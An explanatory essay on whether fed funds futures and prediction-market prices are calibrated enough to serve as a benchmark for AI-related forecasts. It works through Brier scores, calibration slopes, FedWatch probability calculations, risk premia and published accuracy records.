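# Fed funds futures as a calibrated benchmark for forecasts of AI policy and AI milestones

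## What the question asks, and what it takes to show that probabilities are calibrated

The federal funds rate is the interest rate that US banks charge one another for overnight loans. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), made up of Federal Reserve governors and regional Reserve Bank presidents, sets a target range for it. According to the Federal Reserve, the committee has eight regularly scheduled meetings a year. It announces its decision on the second afternoon of each meeting.

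Traders can take a position on these decisions through fed funds futures, exchange-traded contracts that settle on the average effective federal funds rate over a calendar month. The effective rate is the rate at which banks actually lent, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes it for each business day. The contract's rulebook chapter, CME Group's *30-Day Federal Funds Futures*, sets the price at 100 minus the average rate, so an average of 4.3275% corresponds to a price of 95.6725. With some assumptions about which decisions are possible, anyone can use the price to calculate an implied probability, which is the probability of an event computed from a market price. News reports that "markets see a 75% chance of a cut" are usually based on that calculation.

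Event contract prices take less arithmetic to convert into probabilities. Each contract pays one dollar if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise, so a price of 62 cents looks like a probability of 62%. The two dominant exchanges are Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi opened in 2021, supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Polymarket's main exchange is offshore, and the company says it blocks US users there, but it has also bought a smaller CFTC-approved exchange, as the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) explains.

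Both have grown very quickly. A proposed CFTC rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), puts 2025 trading on all the event exchanges the agency supervises at just over $25 billion. Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). About $68 billion of that was parlays, bets that pay only if several events all occur. Most of the money is on sports. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that the midterm elections drew $2.7 billion in total across the two exchanges. An exchange's total volume therefore gives little idea of how much money is behind any one price, such as the price of a contract on an AI bill in Congress.

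### Two questions

Close to a meeting, fed funds futures have a good record as forecasts of the Fed's decision. Whether traders can also forecast the passage of an AI law, or the date by which an AI system will pass some test, is a separate question.

- Can the record on rate decisions serve as a benchmark, a reference forecast against which people measure the accuracy of other forecasts?
- Do prices on AI events deserve the same trust as prices on rate decisions?

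Answering yes to one question doesn't settle the other. Even a superb record for futures on the Fed would not be evidence about a contract on AI legislation that forty people trade. An AI market could also prove accurate on its own evidence, however futures have performed. The obvious differences between the two kinds of market are liquidity (how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much) and horizon (the time between when someone reads a price and when the contract settles). A thin market, one with few traders, little money at stake and a wide gap between buying and selling prices, can keep a wrong price for a long time because nobody earns much by correcting it.

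Even a heavily traded price can differ from the true probability, for two reasons. One is a risk premium, the part of a price that reflects payment for taking on or shedding risk rather than what traders expect. A bank that would lose money if rates rose may knowingly overpay for a contract that pays out in that case. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a Federal Reserve working paper, treat Kalshi's prices as "risk-neutral" probabilities, which risk premia may distort. The other is expectation error, the gap between what traders expected and what happened. Individual errors are unavoidable and amount to a bias only when they don't average out.

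### Calibration, hit rate and resolution

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predicted events happen. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le 2026), a study of 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, gives the example that contracts trading at 62 cents in a well-calibrated market should pay out about 62% of the time.

People often confuse calibration with the hit rate, which is how often the outcome rated most likely occurs. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and all ten happen. The hit rate is perfect, but if 70% had been right for each event, the chance of all ten happening would have been 0.7 to the tenth power, or under 3%. It's more likely that the forecasts were too low. The most quoted result for rate decisions is a hit rate. Diercks and colleagues found that the median and the mode of Kalshi's prices had a perfect record on the day before each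 meeting. They also describe the forecasts as "well-calibrated", but the perfect record can't establish that, because it would be the same whether the favorites had traded at 80 cents or at 99.

Forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. If the FOMC changed rates at 40% of its meetings, a forecaster who gave a 40% chance of a change before every meeting would be perfectly calibrated but would lack resolution, the ability to separate likely from unlikely events.

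### The Brier score and its parts

The usual way to measure all this at once is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. The score is also "proper", meaning that forecasters worsen their expected score if they report anything other than their best estimate (Siegert 2013, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*).

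In an invented example, two forecasters assign probabilities to ten events, five of which occur. One uses only 80% and 20%, while the other ranks the events identically but uses 70% and 30%.

| Event | Outcome | 80/20 forecaster | Squared error | 70/30 forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
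| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.5 | | 0.16 | | 0.17 |

Both have the right favorite in eight cases out of ten, so the hit rate cannot tell them apart. The Brier score can, and a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where the difference comes from:

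Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The first step in computing the parts is to group the forecasts by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in its group, so a high value is bad, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, here 50%. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times its complement, 0.5 × 0.5, and depends only on the events. In the table, four of the five events in the upper group and one of the five in the lower group occurred, so the frequencies are 80% and 20% for both forecasters. For comparison, a third forecaster says 50% every time.

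| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 70/30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Always 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

According to *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), statisticians still disagree on the exact form of the three terms but agree on what each should measure.

By this decomposition, a forecast is worth having only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. Siegert constructs a case in which it doesn't. Events have one of six true probabilities, from 5% to 55%, and the forecaster gets five of the six exactly right but says 100% whenever the true probability is 55%. That error alone makes the reliability term 0.034, which exceeds the resolution of 0.029, so someone who always said 30%, the average, would score better.

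The uncertainty term also makes it risky to compare Brier scores across subjects. If ten of a hundred events occur, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09, much better than the 0.16 in the table, without being able to tell one event from another. So a lower score on rate decisions than on AI questions might only mean that the rate decisions were easier.

### The calibration slope

In the table, the 70/30 forecaster's mistake has a direction: the probabilities sit too close to 50%. The calibration slope puts a number on that. Le fits the equation

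logit(true frequency) = a + b × logit(price)

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, x/(1 − x). The coefficient b is the slope. When a is near zero and b is 1, prices match frequencies. With b above 1 they are too close to 50%, and with b below 1 they are too extreme. For the 70/30 forecaster, logit(0.8) divided by logit(0.7) is 1.386/0.847, a slope of about 1.64. Had the same forecaster said 95% and 5%, the slope would have been about 0.47.

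### How many events a test needs

Ten events are enough to illustrate these quantities and far too few to estimate them. If events with a true probability of 70% are independent, the observed frequency among n of them has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/n). By the common convention, a gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency counts as statistically significant when it reaches 1.96 standard errors. Solving for n gives

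n = 0.21 × (1.96/gap)²

For a gap of 5 points, where events given a 70% probability happen 65% or 75% of the time, n is about 323. For a gap of 10 points, it is about 81. At eight FOMC meetings a year, reaching those numbers would take about 40 years and 10 years, even if every meeting supplied a forecast of 70%.

These figures are somewhat low for a reliable test. When the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap falls below the threshold by chance about half the time, and the test misses a real fault. Detecting the fault 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many events, about 660 for the 5-point gap and 165 for the 10-point gap.

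Reading prices more often adds little evidence about calibration, because a single decision settles every forecast made before a meeting. Diercks and colleagues show that in the weeks before the July 2025 meeting, Kalshi's probability of no change fell below 80% after remarks by Fed officials and rose above 90% after a strong jobs report. Successive decisions aren't fully independent either, because traders who misjudge how far the Fed will raise rates may well be wrong several meetings in a row. The event exchanges have the same problem, despite their large amounts of data. Le estimates that roughly half of the raw variation in calibration slopes across Kalshi's subjects, horizons and trade sizes is estimation noise, once the standard errors account for contracts that depend on the same event.

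A slope uses the record more efficiently because it pools prices at every level, but 81 independent decisions would still leave it with a standard error of about 0.29 if every price had been 70% or 30%, and about 0.17 if every price had been 90% or 10%. In the second case, a true slope of 1.3, at which events priced at 90% happen almost 95% of the time, would be hard to distinguish from perfect calibration. Estimates of the Brier score's components are noisy too. Siegert drew 100 samples of 250 forecasts from the invented setting with the six probabilities, and the standard deviation of the estimated reliability term was more than a third of the true value. At one forecast per FOMC meeting, collecting 250 forecasts would take 31 years.

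The record on rate decisions can rule out gross miscalibration. It is much less able to detect an error of a few percentage points, because the committee's calendar limits the number of decisions, and more trading does not add any.

### What a benchmark must offer

A market price can serve as a benchmark only if its error is known, even if that error is large. If events priced at 70% reliably happen 80% of the time, anyone can correct for the difference. If the error is unknown, we can't tell whether a forecaster who beats the price is skilled or the price was just inaccurate.

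The outcome also has to be clear. Fed funds futures meet this requirement about as well as any contract can. They settle on a number that the New York Fed publishes, and the CME Group rules specify which published figure counts (the first), how to treat weekends and how to round the average. A contract on whether a company has achieved "artificial general intelligence" would need someone to decide what that term means.

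The price also has to exist when the forecast is made. A January forecast that a law will pass by December should be compared with the January price, because the November price reflects ten more months of news. CME Group's *30 Day Federal Funds*, the specification sheet for the futures, lists monthly contracts 60 months ahead, while Kalshi's rate contracts cover roughly the next four meetings. Even a listed contract may not have a recent price. When a Kalshi contract went a day without trades, Diercks and colleagues had to use the last price from an earlier day, and they warn that contracts on unlikely outcomes often trade so little that their prices go stale.

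## How a futures price is turned into a probability

A fed funds futures price is a forecast of one month's average interest rate. To get the probability of a cut, an analyst works out how far a cut would lower that average and what share of that drop the price already reflects.

### A worked example

Suppose the effective rate is 4.33% for the first 15 days of a 30-day month. The FOMC then announces its decision, and the new rate applies for the other 15 days. The futures contract for the month trades at 95.77. The Fed usually changes rates in steps of 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points).

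1. Subtract the price from 100. The result, 4.23%, is the average rate that traders expect for the month.
2. Work out the average if the committee does nothing, which is 4.33%.
3. Work out the average if it cuts by 25 basis points. The rate would then be 4.08% for the second half of the month, and the average would be (15 × 4.33 + 15 × 4.08)/30 = 4.205%.
4. Assume that nothing else can happen. The expected average is then a mixture of the two, weighted by the probability p of a cut: 4.23 = p × 4.205 + (1 − p) × 4.33.
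5. Solve for p, which gives (4.33 − 4.23)/(4.33 − 4.205) = 0.10/0.125, or 80%.

A full cut lowers the month's average by only 12.5 basis points because it applies to half of the days. In general,

p = (old rate − implied average) / (0.25 × share of the month at the new rate)

### How small errors grow

In this example, an error of one basis point in the price moves the probability by 8 percentage points. A price of 95.78 would imply an 88% chance of a cut, and 95.76 would imply 72%. The effect is larger when the meeting is later in the month. If only five days remain after the decision, a cut lowers the month's average rate by about 4.2 basis points, so the same error moves the probability by 24 points.

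The CME Group rulebook sets the smallest price change at half a basis point, falling to a quarter at about the start of the contract month. If only five days of the month remain after the meeting, even the smaller change moves the probability of a cut by 6 percentage points, for example from 60% to 66%, when it is calculated from that contract alone.

The same arithmetic weakens the incentive to correct a price when the meeting falls late in the month. Each basis point is worth $41.67 per contract. For a mid-month meeting, a trader who spots that the implied probability is 8 percentage points too high can expect to make $41.67 per contract. If only five days of the month remain after the meeting, the probability has to be off by 24 points for the same expected gain.

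An analyst also needs the right starting rate, because the effective rate can move within the FOMC's target range. If traders had expected the rate to be one basis point lower all month, whether or not the committee cut rates, the price of 95.77 would have implied a 72% chance of a cut instead of 80%.

In a 2017 post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, Ryan Bush and colleagues found that the effective rate was generally stable within the range but dipped regularly at the end of the month. To allow for this, they assumed that the next dip would match the average dip over the previous six months. The futures contract applies Friday's rate to the weekend, so if a month ends on a Sunday, a dip on the last Friday counts three times. A dip of 5 basis points would then lower the monthly average by half a basis point, and an analyst who ignored it would overstate the chance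 of a cut in the example by 4 points.

### How FedWatch handles late meetings

FedWatch, the calculator on CME Group's website, handles meetings that fall late in a month by using futures for neighboring months. One month in each quarter usually has no FOMC meeting. The rate shouldn't change during that month, so its futures price is a direct forecast of the rate set at the previous meeting.

CME Group illustrates this with the meeting of September 21, 2022. There was no meeting in October, and the October contract, at 96.94, implied a rate of 3.06%. FedWatch takes that as the expected rate at the end of September. The September contract, at 97.4475, implied an average of 2.5525%. The day of the announcement still counts at the old rate, so September had 21 days at the old rate and 9 at the new one. The old rate therefore comes out as

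(2.5525 − 9/30 × 3.06) / (21/30) = 2.335%

The expected rise is 3.06 − 2.335 = 0.725 percentage points, or 2.9 steps of 25 basis points. FedWatch splits the probability between the whole numbers of steps on either side, with 90% on three steps (75 basis points) and 10% on two (50 basis points), since 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9.

Using the second contract makes a large difference when the meeting is late in the month. The table shows how much an error of one basis point in a single futures price changes the probability, for a 30-day month.

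| Days at the new rate | Meeting month's contract alone, old rate known | Meeting month and following month, as in FedWatch |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 points | 8 points |
| 9 | 13.3 points | 5.7 points |
| 5 | 24 points | 4.8 points |

For a meeting early in the month, the starting rate can come from the preceding month's contract if that month has no meeting. FedWatch takes the starting rate for the November 2022 meeting from the October contract. When meetings fall in consecutive months, the tool carries its calculated rates backward until it reaches another month without a meeting, but forward for only one month. This rule determines which calculation the tool uses, since traders price each contract separately and the results from the two directions can disagree slightly.

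CME Group's *Effective Federal Funds Rate Variation Futures* sets out rules for a contract on the difference between the effective rates published one and two business days after a meeting. Turning its price into a probability would require no weighting by days, so an error of one basis point in the price would change the implied probability by 4 percentage points regardless of when in the month the meeting fell.

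### Chaining meetings in a tree

FedWatch also gives probabilities for the level of rates several meetings ahead, by multiplying the probabilities for each meeting along the branches of a tree. In the 2022 example, the November meeting had an 81% chance of a 50-point rise and a 19% chance of a 75-point rise. Combined with September's 10% and 90%, that gives the following totals:

| Total rise by November | How it could happen | Probability |
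|---|---|---|
| 100 basis points | 50, then 50 | 8.1% |
| 125 basis points | 75, then 50, or 50, then 75 | 75.1% |
| 150 basis points | 75, then 75 | 16.7% |

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two decisions are independent, which is a strong assumption. High inflation might lead the committee to make large rises at both meetings, or a large rise in September might reduce the need for another in November.

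CME Group's *The CME FedWatch Tool Aggregated Enhancement Explained* includes an invented example in which two methods give very different probabilities from the same futures prices. Futures imply rates of 5.125% for May, 5.25% for June and 5.375% for July, and CME Group reads the difference between successive months as a 50% chance of a rise at each of the June and July meetings. The tree then gives a 25% chance of no rise by the end of July, 50% for one rise and 25% for two. FedWatch's newer "aggregated" view compares July directly with May. The difference is 0.25 points, or exactly one step, so this view gives a 100% chance of one rise.

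Both readings fit the prices, and so would a committee that was going to raise rates at both meetings or at neither, with a 50% chance of each. The probability of no rise by July is 0%, 25% or 50%, depending on how the two decisions are related, which can't be inferred from the futures prices. Someone scoring a forecast of where rates will be in six months against FedWatch would therefore be scoring it partly against CME Group's assumption about how the decisions are related.

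### Where two outcomes are too few

Even for a single meeting, a futures price gives only one number, the expected change in the rate, which is enough to find one unknown probability. If the committee might leave rates unchanged, cut by 25 basis points or cut by 50, there are two unknown probabilities, and many combinations of them fit the same price.

Diercks and colleagues compare futures and Kalshi prices for the September 2025 meeting. With only two outcomes allowed, futures prices implied a 0.75 probability of a 25-basis-point cut. Kalshi's prices implied a lower probability for that cut and spread the rest more widely. Diercks and colleagues think the futures figure probably included the chance of larger cuts. For the October meeting, Kalshi's prices implied some probability for each of seven outcomes.

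The size of the possible error is easy to work out. A probability of 0.75 for one cut means an expected fall of 0.75 steps. Three ways of getting that number are:

| No change | Cut of 25 | Cut of 50 | Chance of any cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| 35% | 55% | 10% | 65% |
| 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The last row is far-fetched, but no futures price could rule it out. Allowing for a rise would widen the range in the other direction, since an 80% chance of a cut and a 5% chance of a rise also give an expected fall of 0.75 steps.

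FedWatch's figures for the December 2026 meeting show a milder version of the problem. On December 4, according to EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Pricing Puts December Rate-Hike Odds at 92.6%* (2026), the tool gave 92.6% to a 25-basis-point rise, 7.4% to a larger one and 0% to no change. The expected rise was 1.074 steps of 25 basis points, and when that number is between one and two, FedWatch's method splits all the probability between one step and two, so no change gets 0%. A 5% chance of no change, 82.6% for one step and 12.4% for two would give the same expected rise. The extra 0.074 steps are less than two basis points, so the 7.4% may only reflect traders expecting the effective rate to settle slightly higher within the new range, rather than any chance of a larger rise.

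Polymarket has a separate contract for each outcome. Macro Markets, a site that republishes Polymarket's prices, had stored them the day before at 95% for a 25-point rise, 3% for 50 points or more and 1% for no change. The disagreement is small here because nearly everyone expected the same decision. The two-outcome assumption causes the largest errors when the decision is in real doubt, which is also when a probability would be most useful.

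### Getting the whole distribution

Unlike futures, Kalshi's contracts on the level of rates each pay a dollar if the upper end of the Fed's target range is above a stated level, called the strike. In an example from Diercks and colleagues, on July 22, 2025, the contract for "above 4.00%" after the December meeting had last traded at 40 cents, and the one for "above 4.25%" at 22 cents. Buying the first and selling the second costs 18 cents and pays a dollar only if the upper end is exactly 4.25%. The implied probability of a target range of 4.00–4.25% is therefore 18%. Repeating the subtraction for each pair of neighboring strikes gives the whole distribution, without assuming in advance that only two outcomes are possible.

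The subtraction depends on up-to-date prices. If "above 4.50%" had last traded at 25 cents, some days before "above 4.25%" traded at 22, the difference would be a probability of minus 3%. Diercks and colleagues prevent such results by starting from the most likely outcome and working outward, so that old prices for unlikely outcomes can't distort the middle of the distribution. They tried using the midpoint between buy and sell offers instead of the last trade, but the gaps between offers on unlikely outcomes were sometimes large enough to cause other problems.

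Options on fed funds futures can also provide a probability distribution. Each option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a futures contract at a fixed price. *What Are the Odds?* (Emmons, Lakdawala and Neely, 2006) used these options to study meetings with more than two plausible results. Each possible target rate implies a different average rate for the month, and so a different payoff for each option. With three possible targets, three option prices give enough equations to solve for the three probabilities. The paper recommends the simpler futures calculation when only one or two outcomes are plausible. Trading in these options stopped after the 2008 financial crisis, so the method cannot be used for current meetings.

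The nearest substitute is options on the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the cost of overnight loans backed by US Treasury securities. The Atlanta Fed's *Market Probability Tracker* uses them to estimate the probabilities of different ranges for interest rates. These options are based on SOFR's average over three months, a period that usually includes more than one FOMC meeting. An average 12.5 basis points below today's rate could result from a 25-basis-point cut halfway through the period or a 50-basis-point cut with a quarter of it left.

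SOFR also isn't the rate the FOMC targets. Diercks and colleagues put the gap between SOFR and the effective fed funds rate at roughly 6 basis points in their 2025 comparison, about a quarter of a normal rate change. Options for the period from mid-September to mid-December 2025 implied that no cuts was the most likely outcome, while Kalshi and fed funds futures put more weight on a 25-basis-point cut. The gap between the two rates probably explains part of this difference. Subtracting 6 basis points from every SOFR-based rate wouldn't reliably correct for the gap, because it varies over time.

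### Why prices also reflect risk

All of these methods, including subtracting Kalshi strikes, produce risk-neutral probabilities. These are the probabilities that would make every price equal to its expected payoff if traders didn't care about risk. Actual probabilities, which economists call "physical", can be different.

Emmons and colleagues borrow a comparison with fire insurance. If homeowners pay $1,200 a year for a policy that pays out $1,000 a year on average (invented figures), anyone who calculated the risk of fire from the premium alone would overestimate it by 20%.

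The same reasoning applies to a contract on a rate cut. Suppose traders all believe that the chance of a cut is 70%, and a dollar is worth 20% more to them if the Fed cuts, because cuts tend to come when the economy is weak. Ignoring interest, the contract's price would be

(0.7 × 1.2) / (0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.74

The price is 74 cents, although nobody thinks the probability is 74%. If the 20% applied at every price level, the odds would always be too high by a factor of 1.2. In the calibration equation from the previous section, that would leave the slope b at 1 and move the intercept a to about −0.18, so a test of the slope alone would miss the error.

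It is hard to tell from a futures price whether the distortion raises or lowers the implied rate. Bonni Brodsky and colleagues, on Liberty Street Economics in 2016, suggested that investors at the time wanted insurance against a return to very low interest rates, which would pull the rates implied by futures below what people expected. Before the 2008 crisis, estimates had usually put implied rates above expected rates. Diercks and colleagues suggest that large institutions in the SOFR market in 2025 may have been paying for protection against rates staying high.

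A gap between prices and surveys doesn't prove a risk premium exists, either. Brodsky and colleagues took the probabilities that financial firms had reported in a New York Fed survey and changed them as little as possible to make their average match the futures market. For the December 2015 survey, this meant roughly tripling the probability of the lowest rates at the end of 2017 and 2018. The difference might have been what investors paid for insurance, or the investors setting the price might have been more pessimistic than the average firm in the survey. A futures price doesn't show which explanation is right, and the investors who set it may change from month to month.

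*Market-Based Probabilities*, by Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, argues that policymakers should want risk-neutral probabilities because these take account of how much people value money in good times and bad. That's reasonable for weighing the costs and benefits of a policy, but in a test of calibration the extra weight on bad outcomes is an error. Analysts often ignore the risk premium over short horizons. Bush and colleagues did so for simplicity, citing research that found the premiums small or negligible close to a meeting. But an unnoticed premium of one basis point would move the probability in the worked example by 8 percentage points, as would any other error of that size in the price.

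### What could carry over to AI

The futures calculation relies on a published interest rate, a known date and a few possible outcomes, each of which would change the rate by a predictable amount. An AI event, such as a new law or model, could affect the price only by changing what traders expected the Fed to do, and nobody could work backward from the price to the probability that the law would pass.

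Only the method or the accuracy record of fed funds futures could therefore carry over to AI forecasts. Much of the method is unnecessary for an event contract on AI, since its price already refers to the event itself, but subtracting neighboring prices is still useful. If a contract on a bill becoming law by June trades at 30 cents and one for December at 45, the implied probability that it becomes law between those dates is 15%. Old prices and risk premiums can still distort this figure, and only a record of accuracy could justify trusting it as a forecast.

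## How well futures have predicted FOMC decisions

The direct way to test whether futures-implied probabilities are calibrated is to collect them from many meetings, group them by size, and count how often the predicted change happened in each group. No published study seems to have done this for fed funds futures. People who say the probabilities are well calibrated close to a meeting rely instead on how far the implied interest rate was from the actual one and how often the most likely outcome occurred.

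Small rate errors are reassuring, but they fit both good and bad calibration. Suppose the FOMC always chooses between two outcomes that are 25 basis points apart. If the favorite has probability p and wins a share w of the time, the average miss is 25 × [w(1 − p) + (1 − w)p] basis points. Three very different markets would then have nearly the same average error:

| Probability of the favorite | How often the favorite wins | Average error | Calibration |
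|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 100% | 2.0 basis points | Too cautious |
| 96% | 96% | 1.9 basis points | Correct |
| 98% | 94% | 1.9 basis points | Overconfident |

In the last row, the unlikely outcome happens three times as often as the price implies, but the average error does not show this. Rate errors are better for showing whether prices are biased in one direction and how quickly they become less accurate as the meeting gets further away.

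### Errors at one month and at six

In *Fed Funds Futures in a Post-ZIRP World* (2019), CME Group, which runs the futures market, compares prices four weeks before each meeting with the rate the committee then set. It uses the first contract month that fell entirely after the meeting. Over the first 15 meetings, starting in 2005, the average gap was about 2 basis points, or 8 percentage points of probability on a 25-basis-point move. Later, when the Fed was moving by 50 or 75 basis points at a time, the gap reached 11 basis points.

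Two much larger misses came in January and October 2008, when the Fed made emergency cuts that futures prices four weeks earlier had not reflected. The Fed's cuts totaled 125 basis points in January and 100 in October. After each emergency cut, the implied rate came within 10 basis points of the eventual target.

For 2015 to 2019, CME Group reports only that implied rates stayed almost entirely within the Fed's target range. This is a weak test because the range is 25 basis points wide. An implied rate can be 12 basis points from the middle, about half a standard rate change, and still pass. To its credit, the company left out the nearly seven years when rates stayed near zero. Including them would have made the record look better.

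Piazzesi and Swanson (2008), in *Futures prices as risk-adjusted forecasts of monetary policy*, compared the futures rate at the end of each month from October 1988 to December 2005 with the average fed funds rate one to six months later. The futures rate was too high on average at every horizon.

| Months ahead | Average overprediction, 1988–2005 (basis points) | Equivalent on a 25-basis-point step (percentage points) | Average overprediction after 1994 (basis points) |
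|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 25 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 42 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 64 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 23.2 | 93 | 15.4 |
| 6 | 30.7 | 123 | 21.5 |

The third column divides the error by 25 basis points, which assumes that any rate change applies to the whole contract month. Futures consistently made cuts look less likely than they were, and rises more likely. With the average one-month error, a true 70% chance of a cut would appear as about 58%. At six months the average error is larger than a whole 25-basis-point step, so a probability calculated from the unadjusted price would mean very little.

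The recession estimates in the same paper imply that futures overpredicted the rate four months ahead by an average of about 68 basis points during recessions and 11 outside them. Employment growth and the futures rate together account for 39% of the variation in the six-month errors but only 3% at one month, so an analyst could have predicted a good part of the long-horizon errors and almost none of the one-month errors. This is some of the best evidence in favor of the short-horizon prices, although their average bias was still about 12 percentage points.

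The size of the bias also depends on the years in the sample. Emmons and colleagues reproduce an earlier version of the estimates, based on data ending in 2003, in which the bias at six months was 36.7 basis points. It fell to 30.7 when the sample was extended by two years, during most of which the Fed was raising rates. A sample with more rises and fewer cuts might have shown much less bias.

### Payment for risk or mistaken beliefs

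Piazzesi and Swanson call the predictable part of the gap a risk premium but say they take no position on its cause. Some of their evidence suggests that buyers were paid for taking risk. The gains from buying futures rose in recessions, as returns on other risky assets tend to. Traders whom the CFTC classified as not hedging also bought the contracts when the expected gains were high and sold when they were low, so at least some traders seem to have noticed the bias. They did not trade enough to remove it, which is easier to explain if holding the contracts was risky.

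Schmeling, Schrimpf and Steffensen (2022), in *Monetary Policy Expectation Errors*, reached a different conclusion by adding data on what people in the market expected. They used a survey of about 45 experts at leading financial institutions to split the gap in two:

futures rate − actual rate = (futures rate − survey forecast) + (survey forecast − actual rate)

The first bracket estimates the risk premium and the second is the expectation error. In a hypothetical case, futures imply a rate of 4.30%, experts expect 4.31%, and the actual rate is 4.10%. The gap of 20 basis points between the futures and actual rates then consists of a premium of −1 and an expectation error of 21. The real data were similar, with essentially all of the gap coming from expectation errors and a small, slightly negative premium.

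A negative premium is plausible because fed funds futures gain value when rates fall, which usually happens in a downturn. Buyers may accept a small average loss in return for that protection.

When the experts correctly predicted the direction of rates, they tended to underestimate the size of the change, and much more so for cuts than for rises. Falls in stock prices predicted larger errors, but rises had no predictive power. Schmeling and colleagues think that traders had too few chances to learn how the Fed responds to large, rare, negative shocks, and so kept underestimating how far it would cut. They found that stock prices predicted the gap in the same way in six other currency areas, including the euro area and Japan.

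The split assumes that the surveyed experts shared the beliefs of the traders who set the price, which may not be true. But surveys at least measure beliefs directly, and the pattern after bad shocks is hard to explain with a constant risk premium. I would put more weight on expectation errors, but I wouldn't rule out a risk premium that varies over time.

The two explanations call for different corrections. Suppose the contract for three months ahead implies a 50% chance of a single cut, with the expected rate 12.5 basis points below today's. Outside recessions, futures overpredicted the rate at that horizon by about 7 basis points on average. If that gap was a risk premium, an analyst should subtract it from the implied rate even in calm times, which raises the chance of a cut to about 79%. The adjustment would stay valid as long as traders demanded the same premium.

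If the bias came from misjudging the Fed after bad shocks, the analyst should mostly leave the 50% unchanged in calm times and adjust it only after something like a fall in stock prices. The correction would also become outdated as traders learned from their mistakes. In a downturn, both approaches move the forecast toward deeper cuts, so past recessions provide little evidence about which is right.

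The cause also matters for anyone using futures as a benchmark. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts deeper cuts than futures prices imply. If traders were mistaken, the forecaster knew something they didn't. But if the price included a risk premium, the forecaster may have had the same beliefs as the traders and scored better only because a forecast doesn't include that premium.

### Counting correct calls

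The best-known recent figures come from *Watching the FedWatch* (Bonini, Huang and Simaan, 2026), which found that the FedWatch method predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time 30 days before the meeting, compared with 75% for a conventional reading of fed funds futures. A 2025 draft of the paper covered 232 scheduled meetings from May 1994 to March 2024, according to LeCompte's *Using CME FedWatch to Time Bonds*. Over 232 meetings, the two rates would come to roughly 204 and 174 correct predictions.

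Both methods use the same futures prices, so the difference of 30 meetings comes from how the analyst converted prices into predictions, not from traders' foresight.

The sample also includes about 55 meetings from the years after the financial crisis when rates stayed near zero and predicting no change was easy. If both methods got all of those right, their hit rates on the other 177 meetings were about 84% and 67%. The sample is also restricted to scheduled meetings, so it leaves out emergency decisions, such as those of 2008, which futures had failed to anticipate.

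As with any hit rate, 88% correct is compatible with probabilities that were too cautious, accurate or overconfident.

### Kalshi's perfect record

Diercks and colleagues come closest to a real calibration test, but they apply it to Kalshi's prices, which give a full distribution, and not to futures. They first compare average errors since 2022. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's errors were similar to those of the professionals in a New York Fed survey. With about 60 days to go, they were slightly smaller than those of futures. On the day of the meeting, the comparison looked like this:

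| Forecast | Mean absolute error (basis points) | Root mean square error (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fed funds futures | 1 | 2 |
| Kalshi, average of the distribution | 1 | 3 |
| Kalshi, median | 0 | 0 |
| Kalshi, most likely outcome | 0 | 0 |

Root mean square error gives extra weight to large misses. Kalshi's "perfect" record comes from its median and most likely outcome, which beat futures by a statistically significant margin. The average of Kalshi's distribution, the natural counterpart of a futures price, did no better than futures.

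Diercks and colleagues attribute the difference to a single meeting, in September 2024, when traders thought the Fed might cut by either 25 or 50 basis points. Kalshi's prices implied that 50 was more likely, and the Fed cut by 50. Suppose the market had given 60% to the larger cut and 40% to the smaller one. A forecast of the most likely outcome would have earned a perfect score, while the average of the same probabilities would have been a cut of 40 basis points, an error of 10. If the market had instead given 49% to the larger cut and 51% to the smaller one, the most likely outcome would have been wrong by 25 basis points.

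The published errors suggest that futures also favored the right outcome in September 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that the perfect record runs from 2022 through June 2025, which covers 28 scheduled meetings. With a root mean square error of 2 basis points, the squared errors add up to 28 × 2² = 112, so no single miss can have been larger than √112, or 10.6 basis points. On the day of the September 2024 meeting, futures must therefore have implied a cut of at least 39 basis points. If cuts of 25 and 50 were the only options, the method behind FedWatch would turn that into a chance of at least 58% for the larger cut.

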